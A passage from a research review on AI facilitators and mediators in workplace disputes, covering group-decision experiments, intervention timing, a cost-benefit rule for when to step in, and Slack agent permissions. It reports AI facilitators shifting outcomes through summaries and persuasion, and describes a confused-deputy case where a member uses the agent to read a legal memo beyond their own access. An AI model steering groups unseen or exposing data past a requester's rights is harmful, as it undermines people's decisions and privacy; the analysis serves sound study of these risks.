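Participants preferred the public facilitator, rating it significantly higher on seven of eight questions. The biggest difference was in whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some who received private messages disliked that the AI was telling each member something different. Córdova and colleagues cite Do and colleagues, who found in 2022 that private nudges were more effective than public ones but that people saw them as less transparent.

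This seems at odds with Houtti and colleagues' study, whose participants wanted feedback on speaking time to stay private. But the messages were different, and people may want feedback that they talk too much kept private even if they want everyone to see a summary of the candidates. The case for public summaries is stronger when a team is in conflict, because each side may otherwise wonder what the AI is telling the other.

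Private conversations with an AI can also harden positions. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs held discussions with a voice agent that contributed opinions and tried subtle persuasion. When the agent was in the shared call, the pairs examined its contributions more critically, though politeness also pushed them to respond to it. When people had to enter a private room to consult it, they used it to strengthen their own case and overlooked its persuasion because it sounded like agreement. Although this agent was not a facilitator, a salesperson and a compliance specialist who each rehearse their arguments with the company's AI could react the same way.

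### Why other experiments found no such gain

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reports a larger hidden-profile experiment that found no improvement in decisions. The researchers assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, most with five members, to choose a city for a sporting event. Each group had either no help, a one-time reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or an AI facilitator.

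Groups with the AI shared more information, mentioning about three more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the AI, compared with 39% of groups without help. But only 23% of groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help and 30% with a human facilitator. These differences could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the AI helped or harmed the decision.

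The extra facts made little difference because they rarely changed which city was favoured by the facts a group mentioned. If every group had added up the advantages and disadvantages it mentioned, 63% of groups with the AI would have chosen the best city, compared with 60% of groups without help. Many groups also chose another city even though their totals favoured the best one. At the start, each person's own facts had made the same inferior city look best, and what people said about that city was most strongly associated with the final choice.

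*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on a task with no right answer. In them, 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations, $7,200 in total, among charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, on a different set of three charities each time. The first experiment compared three AI models. The second compared no facilitator, a facilitator that mainly summarised, and a "principles-based" one that looked for problems such as agreement without reasons.

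The main measure was how much closer people's individual allocations became after the discussion. It came from a standard statistic, Krippendorff's alpha (α), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. The researchers converted it to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 75α + 25

The facilitators did not significantly raise agreement. The median score was already 91.1 after the first discussion, so even a good facilitator had little room to improve it.

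| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a job candidate | Choose a host city | Divide money among charities |
| Right answer | Yes, and people knew the rule for finding it | Yes, if all facts count equally | No |
| Starting point | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate | Everyone's facts favoured the same inferior city | People had their own preferences |
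| When the AI posted | When a score passed 70 | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addressed it | About four times in five minutes (second experiment) |
| What counted as success | A unanimous vote for the right candidate | A majority naming the best city | Closer agreement |
| Result | Rose from 32.6% to 56.5% | 31% without help, 23% with the AI (not significant) | No significant change |

The difference in starting points probably matters a lot. In each of Córdova and colleagues' groups, one person already favoured the right candidate and the other two disagreed about the alternative, so the facilitator had existing disagreement to work with. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator had to overcome a shared first impression. Its instructions covered making sure everyone contributed and keeping track of pros and cons, but not challenging an early consensus. The experiments also used different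 AI models, so nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

In the privacy dispute, an AI that gets people to share what they know could help with the legal question. Deciding how much user trust to risk is more like dividing money between charities, where a higher agreement score doesn't show whether the team chose well.

### How a summary can change the outcome

An agreement score also can't show whether a facilitator changed what people agreed on. Three people agree perfectly whether they each give a charity 40% of the money or 34.5%. Parisi and colleagues therefore looked at each charity separately. Although the facilitators had no vote, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised.

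The transcripts suggest a simple explanation. The facilitators often repeated the splits people had proposed, including unusual ones. Once an unusual split appears in a summary, it looks like a serious option, and its numbers can become a reference point for everyone else.

The shift is better established than this explanation. Repeating unusual proposals would push different groups in different directions unless most of the unusual proposals for this charity were low. The researchers did not test the explanation, for example by running a facilitator that never repeats numbers. They describe their search for steering as exploratory, and some differences would appear by chance across nine charities and two facilitators, but the largest shifts were too clear to dismiss for those reasons alone.

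In the privacy dispute, suppose most of the team wants to use data from about a fifth of customers, and one salesperson half-jokingly suggests using everyone's. If the AI lists both options, using data from half of customers may start to look like a moderate compromise. If it leaves out the larger figure, it silences someone who may have been serious. The AI can't fully avoid this choice, but it would help if it showed how many people support each proposal and let people withdraw their own proposals before the summary appears.

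Choosing who speaks next can have a similar effect. When Córdova and colleagues' facilitator nudged a quiet member, it also determined which facts the group would hear next. As devil's advocate, it chose one of the losing candidates and gave strong reasons for that person. This goes beyond strict facilitation because the AI is arguing for an option. A product team that has almost agreed on a compromise might not want its AI to pick a rejected plan and reopen the argument. If the team does want a challenge, a person could choose which option to reconsider.

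A facilitator can also dominate a discussion by writing too much. In Parisi and colleagues' first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini averaged 579 words, while the people wrote 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote less than half as much as either model, and participants liked it least. Customer preference could therefore push companies towards facilitators that write more.

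A company can't detect this kind of influence by reading one transcript. People are supposed to change their minds during a discussion, so a shift from their first positions doesn't prove that the AI caused it. A company that makes many similar decisions, such as dividing small budgets, could leave the AI out of a random half and compare the results. That won't work for a one-off dispute, where the company's practical option is to limit what the AI may do. A rule that people make the final decision should also specify who can ask for a summary, who can correct it, and who sets the order of speakers.

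### Does a facilitator make people more included?

In Parisi and colleagues' second experiment, people clearly preferred having an AI facilitator to having none, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But participation was no more equal. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles-based one. People also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion". They are particularly concerned that people reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators shifted the results.

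"Illusion" may be slightly too strong. Someone who sends two messages may reasonably feel more included if the others respond to them, which message counts don't capture. The research on voice found that people care about being taken seriously as well as having the chance to speak. Alsobay and colleagues' results suggest that an AI can broaden participation, since more of their groups heard something new from every member. Neither experiment shows whether the quieter members had more influence on the decision, which is what the compliance specialist would care about most.

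An AI facilitator can also make people uncomfortable when it tries to include them. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, 68% of the AI's messages addressed individual members, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Some participants appreciated the reminder to contribute, but one felt singled out and pressured. In a dispute, a public request for someone's view may force them to take a side in front of their manager. It would be safer to ask privately whether they want to speak.

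### A facilitator or one more contributor

*Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI facilitator with an AI peer that contributed its own ideas. Six groups of four people at a Honda research institute each attempted three digital escape-room puzzles, with 20 minutes for each puzzle. They worked on one with the facilitator, one with the peer and one with neither.

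The facilitator, Fiona, suggested ways to divide the work, gave time reminders and summarised the discussion. The peer, Ava, offered an idea every three minutes and answered questions. The researchers had prepared Ava's ideas in advance, and only about half of them connected the right parts of the puzzle.

Groups scored significantly higher with Fiona than with Ava, but neither condition differed clearly from working without an AI. Ava also increased people's workload. Participants still thought Ava had helped their coordination more, which is another case of people's impressions not matching their results. The experiment had only six groups, so the scores are weak evidence about which role is better.

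Most participants said they forgot or ignored Fiona as time ran short, often because its summaries repeated what they already knew. Its early suggestions had more influence. Two groups that had Fiona in their first session treated its advice on dividing up the work almost as rules and often kept following it in later sessions. A new team might do the same with the first procedure its AI suggests for a disagreement, so the team should choose that procedure deliberately before the AI's suggestion becomes a habit.

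Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that a bad experience with one agent could make participants less willing to use the next. After working with Ava, one participant discouraged teammates from looking at Fiona's summaries. Similarly, if an AI teammate gives poor advice on ordinary work, people may be less willing to accept its help with a later conflict.

### Repairing a mistake

Designers of AI facilitators have to decide whether the system should apologise when it steps in wrongly. In *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024), people who had used a robot wellbeing coach considered how it should respond to various mistakes. They generally preferred a brief apology or no response, but wanted instructions when they could fix the problem themselves.

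The robot coached one person at a time, so nobody else saw its mistakes. In a team, colleagues may see a mistake, so the AI often needs to correct it. Suppose the AI publicly asks the compliance specialist to contribute even though she posted a detailed objection an hour earlier. Colleagues who missed her post may think she has been unhelpful. The AI should correct itself in the same thread and link to her objection, without a long apology that draws more attention to her.

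An apology can repair only a mistake that someone has noticed. A participant whose favourite charity received less money after a summary could not have known that the summary made a difference. These mistakes need a check before the AI posts, such as letting both sides correct its summary of their positions.

### When people want different things

Unlike participants in the hiring and city experiments, people in a real conflict often have a reason to hide a fact. A salesperson may know that last year's campaign led to complaints and hope that nobody asks. If the AI nudges the salesperson to share, the team might learn something it needs to know, but the salesperson could also feel cross-examined by the company. The same nudge might push the compliance specialist to reveal a doubt she had told the AI in confidence.

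The incentives in these experiments also differ from those in a dispute. Córdova and colleagues paid a bonus for a unanimous correct vote, and Parisi and colleagues gave groups that agreed more closely a larger say in the final donations. A salesperson with a revenue target, by contrast, has a reason to hold out. A facilitator that works by helping people reach an agreement they already want may therefore have little effect on the sales team, or may mostly pressure whoever is more willing to give way.

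*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a conflict. One of its three tasks was a negotiation over real money, in which the players had unequal bargaining power and the rules prevented an even split. In the other two, groups held an open discussion about policy or had to agree unanimously on a charity. An AI studied hundreds of earlier conversations and the participants' feedback, then wrote its own facilitation rules. The researchers used those rules in 462 new conversations and compared these with 432 earlier ones, in which the facilitator had followed instructions written by people.

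Many of the new rules restrained the facilitator. It stayed silent during rapid exchanges, asked one person one question at a time, and avoided suggesting numbers that might anchor the group. It posted about 25% less often. Average ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and people felt slightly more comfortable speaking.

These differences are small, and the two versions were tested in separate studies, so participants weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. People in the later study also started with lower expectations of AI facilitators. Neither study included groups without a facilitator, so the results can't show whether either version was better than having none.

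The quieter facilitator had no significant effect on whether groups reached their goals, although the figures were all slightly worse. In the negotiation, the share of groups that agreed on a valid division of the money fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. The new rules also sometimes let a group settle quickly when another question might have been useful. In the privacy dispute, that would be a serious fault if the specialist agreed only because the others were in a hurry.

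In their main results, Liu and colleagues report whether the negotiators reached a deal and how they felt about it, but not who got the larger share. When bargaining power is unequal, a facilitator's influence would matter most in how the deal is split. Even after a calm discussion and a valid deal, the weaker player could end up with less than they would have without the AI. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to hold the same negotiation with or without a facilitator and comparing what the weaker player receives.

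## Deciding when to step in: tests on recorded and simulated disputes

Timing is slow to study in live experiments because each group argues only once. Some researchers have instead shown language models recordings of old disputes or had models play the disputants. These tests mainly provide evidence about triggers. They can't settle decision rights, because nobody in a recording can refuse the AI's help. They also don't test limits on information, since the AI reads the whole conversation, or handoffs, since no person takes over.

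### Can a model tell that a dispute is going wrong?

The basketball jersey dispute that an AI later mediated live comes from KODIS, a collection of recorded disputes in which online volunteers played the buyer and the seller. Hale, Kim and colleagues used the recordings in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025) to test whether a language model would step into the right disputes. They gave a fuller account and added a second study in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026).

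GPT-4 read 1,782 disputes one exchange at a time, without seeing how they ended. After each exchange, it rated the case for stepping in on a scale of one to ten. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.16 in settled disputes. They were also higher when people reported more frustration afterwards, whatever the outcome.

The model clearly detected signs of trouble, but its ratings for failed and settled disputes overlapped. If the ratings in each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would miss about a quarter of the failed disputes and flag about a quarter of the settled ones. The averages also include the final exchanges, when someone may already be threatening to walk away. In disputes that failed, the ratings rose during the argument, so the warning was weaker early on, when a mediator could have done more.

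A failed deal is also an imperfect sign that people needed help. If the compliance specialist in the privacy dispute refuses to approve an illegal plan, the resulting deadlock is the right outcome. Another dispute may count as settled only because one person got tired of arguing.

### What outside raters thought of its timing

Hale and colleagues then compared the model with novice human mediators. The novices read 198 recorded disputes message by message and chose where to step in and what to write. They earned a bonus for stepping into disputes that later failed and for staying out of those that people settled. The researchers picked 20 disputes in which both the novice and the model had stepped in. They showed each of 106 other people one of these disputes with both interventions, without saying which was the model's.

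The raters gave the model 7.66 out of ten for timing and the novices 6.96. They gave the model 7.39 for whether its message made a settlement more likely and the novices 6.33. When asked to choose, 71 raters preferred the model's attempt and 35 the novice's.

Because of how the researchers picked the disputes, the raters never saw one in which the model stepped in but the novice thought intervention was unnecessary. The study therefore can't show whether the model interrupts people who are managing by themselves, a common complaint about Team Agent. Outside raters also have no stake in the dispute, so they can judge whether a message sounds fair and sensible, but not whether the seller would have found it humiliating or whether two colleagues would still be avoiding each other a month later.

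The second study put novice human mediators into 98 live disputes. People settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o then read the transcripts without the mediators' messages and marked where it would have stepped in. In the half of disputes where the novice's timing was closer to the model's, 11% failed, compared with 29% in the other half. This link was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08), but a similar link for the mediators' reasons for stepping in was significant.

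The match between the novices' timing and the model's may partly reflect how easy the dispute was. In a calm dispute, both the novice and the model have little reason to speak, so their timing matches, and the people settle anyway. A long, angry dispute gives them many more chances to differ. The link between matched timing and settlement therefore doesn't show that the novices should have copied the model.

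In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, the researchers chose the AI mediator's cut-off for stepping in from trials on the KODIS recordings, where it had produced more interventions in disputes that failed. In the live test, the AI used that cut-off and interrupted often without clearly preventing deadlocks, which gives some reason for caution.

### ProMediate: six simulated negotiations

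Simulated people can respond to the AI, unlike people in a recording. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a project of Microsoft and the University of Southern California, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to play every negotiator in six cases. The cases came from teaching materials at Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation and involved three to six parties. In one, which is quite close to a workplace conflict, the divisions of a technology company disagree about who will pay for a new information system, whose design to use and who will supervise the staff.

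The researchers compared three arrangements: no mediator, a generic AI mediator, and a "socially intelligent" one. The socially intelligent mediator looked for clashing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. If it rated the need to step in above a threshold, it scored three strategies and used the highest-scoring one. Both mediators used GPT-4.1 in the main comparison.

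GPT-4.1 also scored the consensus:

1. After each message, it worked out the speaker's attitude to every topic the message mentioned. For other topics, it kept the speaker's previous attitude.
2. For each pair of negotiators and each topic, it gave a score from 0 to 1 on five questions: whether they shared goals, understood the problem in the same way, accepted the same terms, sounded willing to cooperate, and had a similar way of reaching decisions.
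3. The researchers averaged these scores across questions, pairs and topics.

The main result is the change in consensus over the conversation:

consensus change = average over the last 10 turns − average over the first 10 turns

The researchers varied the difficulty by telling the negotiators how to behave. The figures below are percentages, each averaged over 30 conversations.

| Negotiators' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
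|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating (easy) | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding difficult topics (easy) | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No set style (medium) | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing (hard) | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the hard setting, where consensus rose by 10.65% with the socially intelligent mediator and 7.01% with the generic one. But when the negotiators avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator. The socially intelligent one scored 4.24 points lower, a larger gap than its 3.82-point lead over no mediator in the hard setting. The table gives only averages, so it is hard to tell which of these gaps could be due to chance.

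The consensus score can also rise without anyone agreeing to anything, because only one of the five questions is about the terms. If the scores on the other four each rose by 0.1 and the score on the terms stayed the same, consensus would rise by 8 points. In the privacy dispute, the two sides could sound friendlier and understand each other better while still disagreeing about whether to use the data.

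### What simulated disputants can't show

Simulated negotiators don't mind interruptions the way people do. When the mediator in ProMediate decided to speak, the software skipped everyone else's turn. Nobody could mute the mediator or move to a private chat, as some of Team Agent's users did. The negotiators also had no careers to protect and no shared past beyond what their instructions described.

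In the main text, 12 students rated 60 conversations 4.18 out of five for naturalness, but in an appendix the figures are 60 students, 200 conversations and a score of 4.35. A conversation can read naturally even if real people would have reacted differently to the same message.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated disputants with the people in 248 KODIS disputes. In their later study of a facilitator that wrote its own rules, Liu and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that simulated people systematically miss the dynamics of conflict, and they chose to learn from human conversations for that reason.

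Newer tests cover more kinds of dispute. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) object that existing tests use only a few subject areas and add noise by scoring every turn on every topic. Their test, SoCRATES, covers eight areas and varies factors such as the negotiators' emotional reactivity. *ProMediConv* (2026) uses 972 Chinese legal mediation cases and finds that current models still have limits in complex mediation. These more varied tests help show where an AI mediator fails, but they can't show whether employees would tolerate one.

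### Is faster better?

ProMediate also measured how quickly the mediator responded when consensus dropped. In the hard setting, the socially intelligent mediator was faster, with a latency of 3.71 compared with 15.98 for the generic one. The abstract lists these two figures in the opposite order from the consensus figures, so a reader could think the generic mediator was faster. The abstract describes the difference as "77% faster", while the main text puts it at about three times faster. The socially intelligent mediator's delay was 77% shorter, so the generic mediator took 4.3 times as long to respond.

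The unit of latency is also unclear. Liu and colleagues define latency as the number of turns before the mediator speaks, but their tables give it in seconds. Anyone who wants to copy the design needs to know which unit applies, since four seconds and four turns are very different delays in a team chat.

*Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate*, a post for Microsoft, reports that the socially intelligent mediator "acted sooner and hit the right moments". This mediator also spoke more often, and its instructions suggested stepping in every five to seven turns. Speaking more often partly explains why it acted sooner, because a mediator that posts every second turn will always respond quickly to a drop in consensus, even if it pays no attention to the discussion.

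The other results don't show that speed helped. The researchers compared how steeply consensus rose in the five turns before and after each intervention. By this measure, the generic mediator's interventions worked better in three of the four settings, including the hard one (1.75% compared with 0.59%). The socially intelligent mediator's lead in the hard setting may therefore have come from stepping in more often rather than from better timing. In a separate comparison of three models on one case, the slowest model had the largest gain in consensus and the fastest had the smallest, though three models are too few to show that waiting helps.

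The best evidence on speed comes from people who judged the timing of messages in their own conversations. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, recorded 35 group chats in which 89 people discussed research or planned trips and events. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as one giving the price of a hotel. Each message's writer and the rest of their group then marked the best moment to send it and the period in which it would have been acceptable.

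The researchers gave each message to 15 language models, which followed the chat one turn at a time and decided when to post it. The models posted 46.4% of the messages before any participant's acceptable period had begun, and only 1.0% after every such period had ended. They mostly had trouble judging the right moment as the chat unfolded. When they could see the whole chat, 92.7% of their choices were acceptable to at least one participant, compared with 50.5% when they decided live. Letting them see five turns ahead raised this only to 52.2%.

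The models rarely considered waiting. In the reasoning the researchers could inspect, 92.8% of the justifications for posting were that the message was relevant, and in 0.14% the models explicitly considered holding it for later. In the privacy dispute, such an AI might post the legal rules on customer data as soon as someone mentions customers, before the team has worked out what it wants to do.

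People who had not taken part in the chats also struggled, posting too early 39.7% of the time, which is another reason not to rely on outside raters to judge timing. But these chats were not disputes, and participants judged the timing with hindsight. A hotel price that arrives late is just useless, but a late response to a threat could leave someone in danger. The results are a good reason not to reward speed in ordinary disagreements, but they don't justify waiting when someone may be unsafe.

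### Human facilitators hold back more

Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, compared how ten experts in computational social science and six openly available models judged whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or do nothing. They sampled 1,224 six-comment excerpts from online and spoken discussions, of which 721 were usable.

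Most of the experts usually chose to do nothing. The models chose to step in much more often, mainly to encourage people. In the cases where the models disagreed most strongly with every expert, participants were just telling stories or sharing opinions. An AI like this might not accuse anyone, but the product team would soon tire of its frequent encouragement.

The experts also disagreed with each other. In one excerpt about injustice during the First World War, half wanted to reward the early politeness and half wanted to curb the later aggression. So a company can't assume there is one correct moment for its AI to step in.

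In a second test, the models predicted whether a real facilitator would speak next. Depending on the model, a facilitator did speak at 24% to 41% of the moments flagged, excluding models that nearly always gave the same answer. A smaller classifier trained for the task did somewhat better overall. Some of the other flagged moments may also have deserved help, since a facilitator can miss things. The models were too passive in most kinds of discussion but too eager in arguments between Wikipedia editors, which were the only written discussions in this test and the only source chosen for escalating disputes. A team's argument in a chat channel is more like those arguments than like a radio debate.

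These were older models, but Wang and colleagues tested much newer ones and still found that they spoke too early.

Liu and colleagues' system, GUIDE, produced the rules that made their facilitator quieter than its predecessor in live groups. One AI component drew lessons from recorded conversations, and another turned those lessons into rules. An AI judge then compared the choices made under the new rules with those made under the previous version, and the process repeated.

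The researchers tested the final rules on 736 moments from unseen conversations. The judge preferred GUIDE's choice to the earlier facilitator's 61.4% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. GUIDE did best at moments when the earlier facilitator had spoken, and almost half of its wins came from rules about holding back. The judge's choices agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

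But judging each moment separately can reward too much silence. Staying quiet may seem right at each of twenty moments, yet someone whose colleagues keep ignoring them could reasonably feel that the AI should have spoken at least once. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also note that people in the live study rated GUIDE lower as a facilitator, even though it had done best on the recordings.

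### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if few conversations need help. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI reads 1,000 stretches of a team's chat, of which 50 need help. It correctly flags 40 of those 50 (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%).

| | AI raises an alert | AI stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team needs help | 40 | 10 | 50 |
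| Team doesn't need help | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts, about 30%, are right. Because the detector also correctly ignores 855 ordinary stretches, a supplier could truthfully advertise it as correct 89.5% of the time, although a detector that never raised an alert would be correct 95% of the time.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common conflict is. In the original KODIS exercise, about one dispute in five ended without a deal. If 200 of the 1,000 stretches needed help, the same detector would be right in 160 of 240 alerts, or 67%. A product that does well on recorded arguments can therefore do much worse in a channel where people mostly discuss schedules and bugs.

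A company can make the detector stricter, but the detector will then miss more stretches that need help. If a stricter setting caught 60% of the 50 stretches and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, 30 of 49 alerts would be right, but the AI would miss 20 stretches instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to make this choice, developed for LookOut, a scheduling and meetings assistant. According to Mutlu's course notes on the timing of AI assistance, Horvitz's analysis compares acting, starting a dialogue and doing nothing, and two probability thresholds separate these options. A simplified version works for an AI teammate.

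Let p be the chance that the team needs help. Stepping in brings a benefit B if the team needs it and does harm H if it doesn't. Staying silent counts as zero, so B is the improvement over what would have happened without the AI. The expected value of acting is:

pB − (1 − p)H

This is above zero, and acting beats silence, when:

p > H / (B + H)

If B is 4 and H is 6, the AI should act without asking only if it is more than 60% sure. The detector in the example was right in about 30% of its alerts, so acting on all of them would do more harm than good. Acting on the 40 correct alerts would bring a benefit of 160 (40 × 4), and acting on the 95 false ones would do harm of 570 (95 × 6).

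The AI could also ask whether the team wants help. Suppose that asking costs c, in interruption and annoyance, and always gets a true answer. The AI then steps in only if the team needs it, so the expected value of asking is:

pB − c

Asking beats silence when p is above c/B. It beats acting straight away when the harm it avoids, (1 − p)H, is greater than its cost, which means that p is below 1 − c/H. Asking is therefore the best choice when:

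c/B < p < 1 − c/H

If c is 0.6, the AI should stay silent at probabilities below 0.15, ask between 0.15 and 0.9, and act without asking above 0.9. An alert that is right 30% of the time is therefore a good reason to ask. Asking after all 135 alerts would bring a benefit of 160 and a penalty of 81.

With these values for B and H, asking is also not worthwhile if c, the burden of asking, is 2.4 or more. That burden will probably rise with each question, since people may tolerate one question a week but not five a day.

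### When people don't answer truthfully

The rule depends on getting a true answer, which people in a conflict have reasons not to give. A junior employee may say everything is fine because her manager might find out what she said. In the live test of an AI that asked before stepping in, most people answered, but they weren't arguing with a colleague.

Suppose that only half of the teams that need help say so, and that the AI does nothing if people say no or don't reply. Asking then brings half the benefit and is better than staying silent only when p is above 0.30. The example's alerts are right slightly less often than that, so asking after every alert would bring a benefit of 80 and a harm of 81.

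Some people will also say yes when the team doesn't need help. A salesperson who wants the AI to back the campaign might call an ordinary objection a conflict. If r is the share of teams needing help that say yes, and f is the share of other teams that say yes, the expected value of asking becomes:

rpB − f(1 − p)H − c

| Answers | Range of p in which asking is best |
|---|---|
| Everyone answers truthfully | 0.15 to 0.90 |
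| Half of those who need help say so | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Half of those who need help say so, and a tenth of the others also say yes | 0.46 to 0.65 |

When answers are unreliable, the AI should act without asking at a lower p, since asking would lose much of the benefit. This is a reason to make answering safer, by asking privately and saying who will see the reply, but not to override a refusal. A team's view of its own argument may be more accurate than the detector's output, and a rule that treats refusals as errors would take away people's right to be left alone.

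### Choosing the numbers

A company needs a believable value for p to use the rule, and a language model's rating can't serve as p until someone has checked it against real conversations. Nobody had done this for Spritz's cut-off. With the team's consent, the company could run the detector silently for a month, then ask people whether they had wanted help in a sample of high-rated conversations and a sample of low-rated ones. If they had wanted help in 12 of 40 conversations rated seven, p for that rating would be about 0.3. The low-rated sample is needed to find conversations where people wanted help but the detector missed it.

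Estimates of the benefit should also account for what people would have done themselves. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of a good intervention, which requires the AI to stay silent when a group is already making progress or repairing the problem. If the salesperson is typing an apology, a message from the AI has little benefit and could spoil the apology.

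Each level of intervention needs its own values for benefit and harm. Reminding the product team that the data question is still open does little harm, even if they already know. If the benefit were 4 and the harm 1, the AI could post the reminder when p was above 0.2. Telling the director that two colleagues are fighting could do far more harm. If that harm were nine times the benefit, the AI would need to be 90% sure before doing so, and these tests provide no evidence that a detector can reach that level of confidence with a real team.

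Adding up benefits and harms can also hide who bears them. An intervention that scores +6 for the compliance specialist and −2 for the salesperson has the same total as one that scores +2 for each of them, but the first leaves the salesperson worse off. The people in the channel should therefore agree on these values before a dispute, including how many unnecessary interruptions they would accept to catch one argument that needed help.

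## What the AI may read and do: product permissions and employment law

A team can agree on when its AI should step in and still find that the AI has read things it shouldn't have. In the tests on recorded disputes, the model received the whole conversation. At work, a product's settings determine what an agent can open, and the law limits what an employer may do with the contents. These settings and laws therefore mainly govern information. They also affect decision rights, because settings determine who can switch the agent off and some laws require a person who can overrule it. They provide little more than defaults for triggers and almost nothing for handoffs.

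Vendors' documentation describes how they intend their products to work. It doesn't show whether the permission barriers work, or whether people in a conflict understand them.

### One agent, shared by the channel

Claude Tag is an agent for the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Tag* (June 2026), describes a single Claude in each channel, shared by everyone there. Anyone can give it a task by typing its name, and a colleague can pick up the task where the first person left off. The product was still in public beta in December, so its details may change.

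Administrators decide what Claude can reach by creating accounts for it in other systems, such as file storage or a data warehouse, and attaching them to all of Slack, one workspace or a single channel. Claude acts under these accounts, and what it can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked", according to Anthropic's *Agent identity*. Anthropic's overview explains that Claude starts with no access of its own to outside systems, so it can't open personnel files through the channel until an administrator connects them.

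Claude can also speak without being asked. The launch announcement called this "ambient" behaviour and said companies could enable it, but Anthropic's *Restrict access* describes automatic replies as on by default. A small classifier used to judge each message separately. Claude now reads the channel's messages together and chooses between a short reply, longer work in a thread, adding the message to work in progress, and silence, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026). Anthropic grades these choices partly on whether a person would be better suited to respond. That test is sensible for a conflict, but the announcement's example is two engineers chasing the same bug. Anthropic reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at judging when to respond, but doesn't give the error rate before or after.

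When Claude watches a channel, it stops reading top-level messages once about 100 have arrived since it last posted, according to Anthropic's *How it works*. It could therefore miss a busy channel turning hostile. Its ambient behaviour also includes following up on threads that have gone quiet without a resolution, which could reopen an argument that two people had already settled in person.

Any member can turn automatic replies off. By default, any member can also remove Claude from the channel with a typed command, as Anthropic's *When Claude responds* describes. Any member can bring it back, so a removal may not last. In the privacy dispute, a salesperson could remove Claude just after it asks whether the legal department has seen the plan, and the compliance specialist could invite it back a minute later, because the product has no rule for deciding between them.

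Claude's memory also depends on the channel. Claude keeps notes on things like conventions, who owns what, and the channel's decisions. Notes from a private channel stay there, but in a public channel Claude can also save workspace notes, which it reads everywhere in the workspace. Anthropic lets anyone in a channel read and change that channel's notes. For example, a salesperson could tell Claude to forget that campaigns need the compliance specialist's approval. The specialist could see the request in the channel, but might miss it in a busy week.

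One-to-one direct messages, by contrast, run on the person's own Claude account, with that person's tools, and Claude keeps separate notes for those conversations. A group direct message uses shared accounts, as a channel does, so three people who move their dispute there don't get the same separation.

### Why the agent can open what a member can't

Because access belongs to the channel, a member can learn things through Claude that their own account would not show them, such as the contents of a frank memo from the lawyers about the campaign.

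1. An administrator gives Claude an account that can read the legal department's folder and attaches it to the campaign channel.
2. A salesperson who can't open the folder asks Claude what the lawyers think.
3. Claude's request passes through a proxy, a checkpoint on the network. The proxy checks whether the channel has access and adds the account's credentials.
4. The storage system accepts Claude's account and returns the memo.
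5. Claude posts a summary in the thread, where everyone in the channel can read it.

By design, no system checks the salesperson's own rights at any step. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* confirms that Claude can summarise a document the asker's account can't open. Anthropic chose this design because, according to its *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, several people may steer the agent at once and it may keep working after they have logged off, so no single person's permissions would always be the right ones.

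Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights does something for a person with narrower ones. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns of "authorization laundering". In its example, a product manager gets the agent to reverse a software release, which the manager could not do directly. The Alliance recommends checking the requester's permissions as well as the channel's. Anthropic said in June that it planned an optional check of this kind, but its documentation in December still described access by channel. Until such a check is available, an administrator can limit the agent's access in each channel to what the least-privileged member may see. This closes the gap but makes the agent less useful to everyone else.

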